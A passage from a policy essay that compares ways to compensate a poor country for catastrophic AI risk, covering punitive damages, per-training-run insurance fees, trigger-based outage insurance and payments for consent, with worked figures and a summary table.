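N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction compares this accident with others, and it is larger if the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. In the simplest case it equals 1.

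The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Liability does not cover $9.9 billion of its expected yearly harm, so N is $9.9 billion. If a near miss would do $1 billion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, CT is $10 million. The victims' loss is 100 times CT, so the punitive award is 100 times N, or $990 billion, of which the developer could pay about a tenth.

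If the yearly chance of a near miss is 20 per cent, CT is $200 million and the award is $49.5 billion, which the developer can pay. The size of the accident cancels out, so the award is N divided by the chance of a near miss. With these figures, the scheme works in full only if that chance is at least 9.9 per cent a year, or slightly more once the developer pays for the accident itself.

Weil's post is unclear on this, because at one point it suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. The total award would then be $9.9 billion. The developer could easily pay that, but at a 1 per cent annual chance its expected payment would be only $99 million a year, about 1 per cent of what it should be.

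If the $10 million attack on Lowland's hospital were the only near miss, and such attacks had a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the formula would give Lowland the whole $49.5 billion, more than eight times its national income. Courts are unlikely to award that much. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss would rarely be constitutional, and this award would be almost 5,000 times the loss. At nine to one, Lowland would get $90 million in punitive damages on top of $10 million for its loss, a small sum for the developer.

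Weil (2024) acknowledges other difficulties in *The limits of liability*. If a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, the scheme never charges anyone. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and a judgment from Lowland's courts would be hard to enforce against a company with few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, so he wants courts to give heavy weight to the link between the two.

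Trout doubts that juries could estimate that link, and expects the signal to be so indirect that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than good engineering. His objection is reasonable, but most boards would take seriously a 20 per cent chance of losing half the company's assets.

### A fee for every training run

Trout proposes charging developers before any catastrophe, through compulsory government insurance for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. The US government once charged nuclear plants for similar cover at a fixed rate per unit of power output, so operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

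The hard part is setting the fee, since the companies know the most about the risk and want to pay little. Trout proposes that the government estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. The government would ask each expert for an estimate and a guess at the others' answers, and would pay more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly would then earn the most by doing the same. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

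A perfectly priced fee for the example developer would be $9.9 billion a year. If the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $99 million. Experts' estimates of the most extreme risks differ by at least a hundredfold, so changing a few survey respondents could move the fee by billions.

Lowland would receive no money from this. Trout would spend the fees on public purposes such as safety research, adding to the funding of projects that developers choose to support. His proposal does not mention victims abroad. If Northland instead shared a $9.9 billion fee among all countries by population, Lowland would get about $5 million a year. Lowland would gain more from a lower chance of an epidemic, at no cost to itself.

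### Money that arrives on a trigger

Lowland is much more likely to have a week without working hospitals than an epidemic, and it can arrange money in advance for such an outage. The obvious model is the Caribbean insurance pool that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa. It pays within two weeks once an event passes the threshold in a country's policy, and it had paid out nearly $400 million between 2007 and Melissa. After the 2010 earthquake, Haiti received about $7.75 million, roughly 20 times its premium, but the earthquake caused around $7.8 billion in damage.

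The value of funding arranged before a catastrophe depends on the conditions that trigger payment. When drought ruined Malawi's harvest in 2016, the African Union's insurance pool at first owed it nothing, because the pool's model was set up for a slower-growing maize than farmers had planted and put the number of people in need at only about 20,000. The government counted more than six million. The pool corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months late. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people had died in any other country. They paid about $196 million to poor countries for Covid-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

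An AI insurance policy would need a trigger that outsiders can check within days, without anyone having to prove that AI was involved. It could pay Lowland $20 million if hospitals with a third of the country's beds lost their computers for three days. If that happened once in 20 years, payouts would average $1 million a year, and an insurer might charge $1.5 million. Northland's developers could easily afford the premium. Lowland would be entitled to the same sum as the climate fund's largest grant, within weeks instead of more than a year.

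Such a trigger would work badly for Eastland because its exports shrink over years and its own statisticians would measure the decline. An outage policy does not make an attack less likely, though the insurer could charge a lower premium to hospitals that keep backups.

### Can a government sell its people's consent?

Northland could also pay Lowland to accept the risk. This would answer Nozick's complaint that a victim who is compensated only after the harm never gets to bargain for a share of the gains.

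The price of the risk depends on whose lives are used to value a death. In the example, each Lowlander has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of dying in the epidemic. The vaccine scheme's formula of $18,000 for a death values that risk at $3.60 a person, or $14.4 million a year for the country. Economists infer a value of $10 million a life from American wages, which puts the risk at $2,000 a person, or $8 billion a year, more than Lowland's national income. Northland would offer close to $14.4 million, and Lowland's finance minister might well accept it.

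Governments already expose their people to danger in return for money or protection, for example by hosting foreign military bases. But they have also decided that countries should not be able to sell their consent to some dangers. In 1988 Italian firms dumped thousands of drums of toxic waste at Koko in Nigeria, in a yard that a local man had rented out for about $100 a month. The Basel Convention, adopted the following year, required the importing government's written consent to shipments of hazardous waste. An amendment in force since 2019 bars rich countries that have ratified it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones, even if the importer agrees.

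A government that accepts compensation can sign away its people's future claims, as the Marshall Islands' government did. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Under a 1986 agreement, it paid $150 million to settle all claims, "past, present and future", although many of the people whose claims it covered did not yet know they were ill. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the settlement fund ran out and American courts rejected their lawsuits.

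Something similar could happen with AI. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state can't complain that an act wronged it if it validly consented to the act, and it can't bring a claim it has waived. Lowland might therefore lose its right to sue if it took a payment "for accepting risk". Countries don't lose that right by taking the climate fund's voluntary grants.

Lowland's consent would also be odd to buy, because Northland doesn't need it. The epidemic would reach Lowland whether or not it had signed, and the International Law Commission's articles give Lowland no power to stop the work. Northland would be paying for Lowland's silence and perhaps for a waiver. A government could defensibly sell a few years of its own diplomatic support, but it has a much weaker right to sell the safety of people who can't refuse, including children and whoever lives there after the next election.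 A referendum would only partly fix that.

### Who still has a reason to be careful?

Suppose again that the developer could halve the risk of catastrophe for $1 billion a year. The table shows what it would save by doing so under each arrangement, if small accidents stayed as frequent. The costs exclude damages for the small accidents themselves.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost per year | Saved by halving the risk | What Lowland receives |
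|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | $50 million | Damages, if anyone can still pay |
| Punitive damages, 1% chance of a near miss | $1 billion | $0 | A share of the award, if it is a victim |
| Punitive damages, 20% chance | $9.9 billion | $4.95 billion | A share of the award, if it is a victim |
| Risk-priced fee | $9.9 billion | $4.95 billion | A lower risk, but no money |
| Outage policy for Lowland | $1.5 million | $0 | $20 million after a bad outage |
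| Fixed payment for accepting risk | $14.4 million | $0 | $14.4 million a year |

The developer would buy the safety programme only in the two rows where it saves more than $1 billion. In the second row, the programme saves the developer nothing, because halving the risk cuts the award from $990 billion to $495 billion and either amount would bankrupt the developer. The last two arrangements pay Lowland for bearing the risk but don't reduce it. A duty to prevent harm could reduce the risk, because Northland could order the developer to adopt the programme, but the duty would work only if somebody could make Northland act.

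The objection to early payments is that they may buy off the countries most likely to demand something better. Paying 100 countries of Lowland's size $14.4 million each would cost $1.44 billion a year, far less than a $9.9 billion fee, so a developer facing the fee would have good reason to offer the payments instead. Small states have disproportionate influence in these arguments. Vanuatu proposed the insurance pool of 1991 and led the campaign for the climate opinion, and it might have done neither if it had depended on yearly payments from an oil company. Donors do seem to give more aid to countries whose votes matter to them. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

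Payments don't always silence people, though. In 1993, Swiss researchers asked residents of Wolfenschiessen whether they would accept a nuclear waste store. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. Vanuatu itself takes aid from large emitters. Refusing payment would leave Lowland with the same risk and less money, which is a lot to ask of a poor country for the sake of everyone's bargaining position.

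The danger of a buy-off is greatest when one government or company decides each year whether to pay again. Lowland could reduce this danger by insisting on a published formula, a fixed term of several years and a clause that preserves its legal claims. It could also ask for engineers and lawyers in place of some of the money, because the right to see Northland's risk assessments is of little use if nobody in Lowland can understand them.
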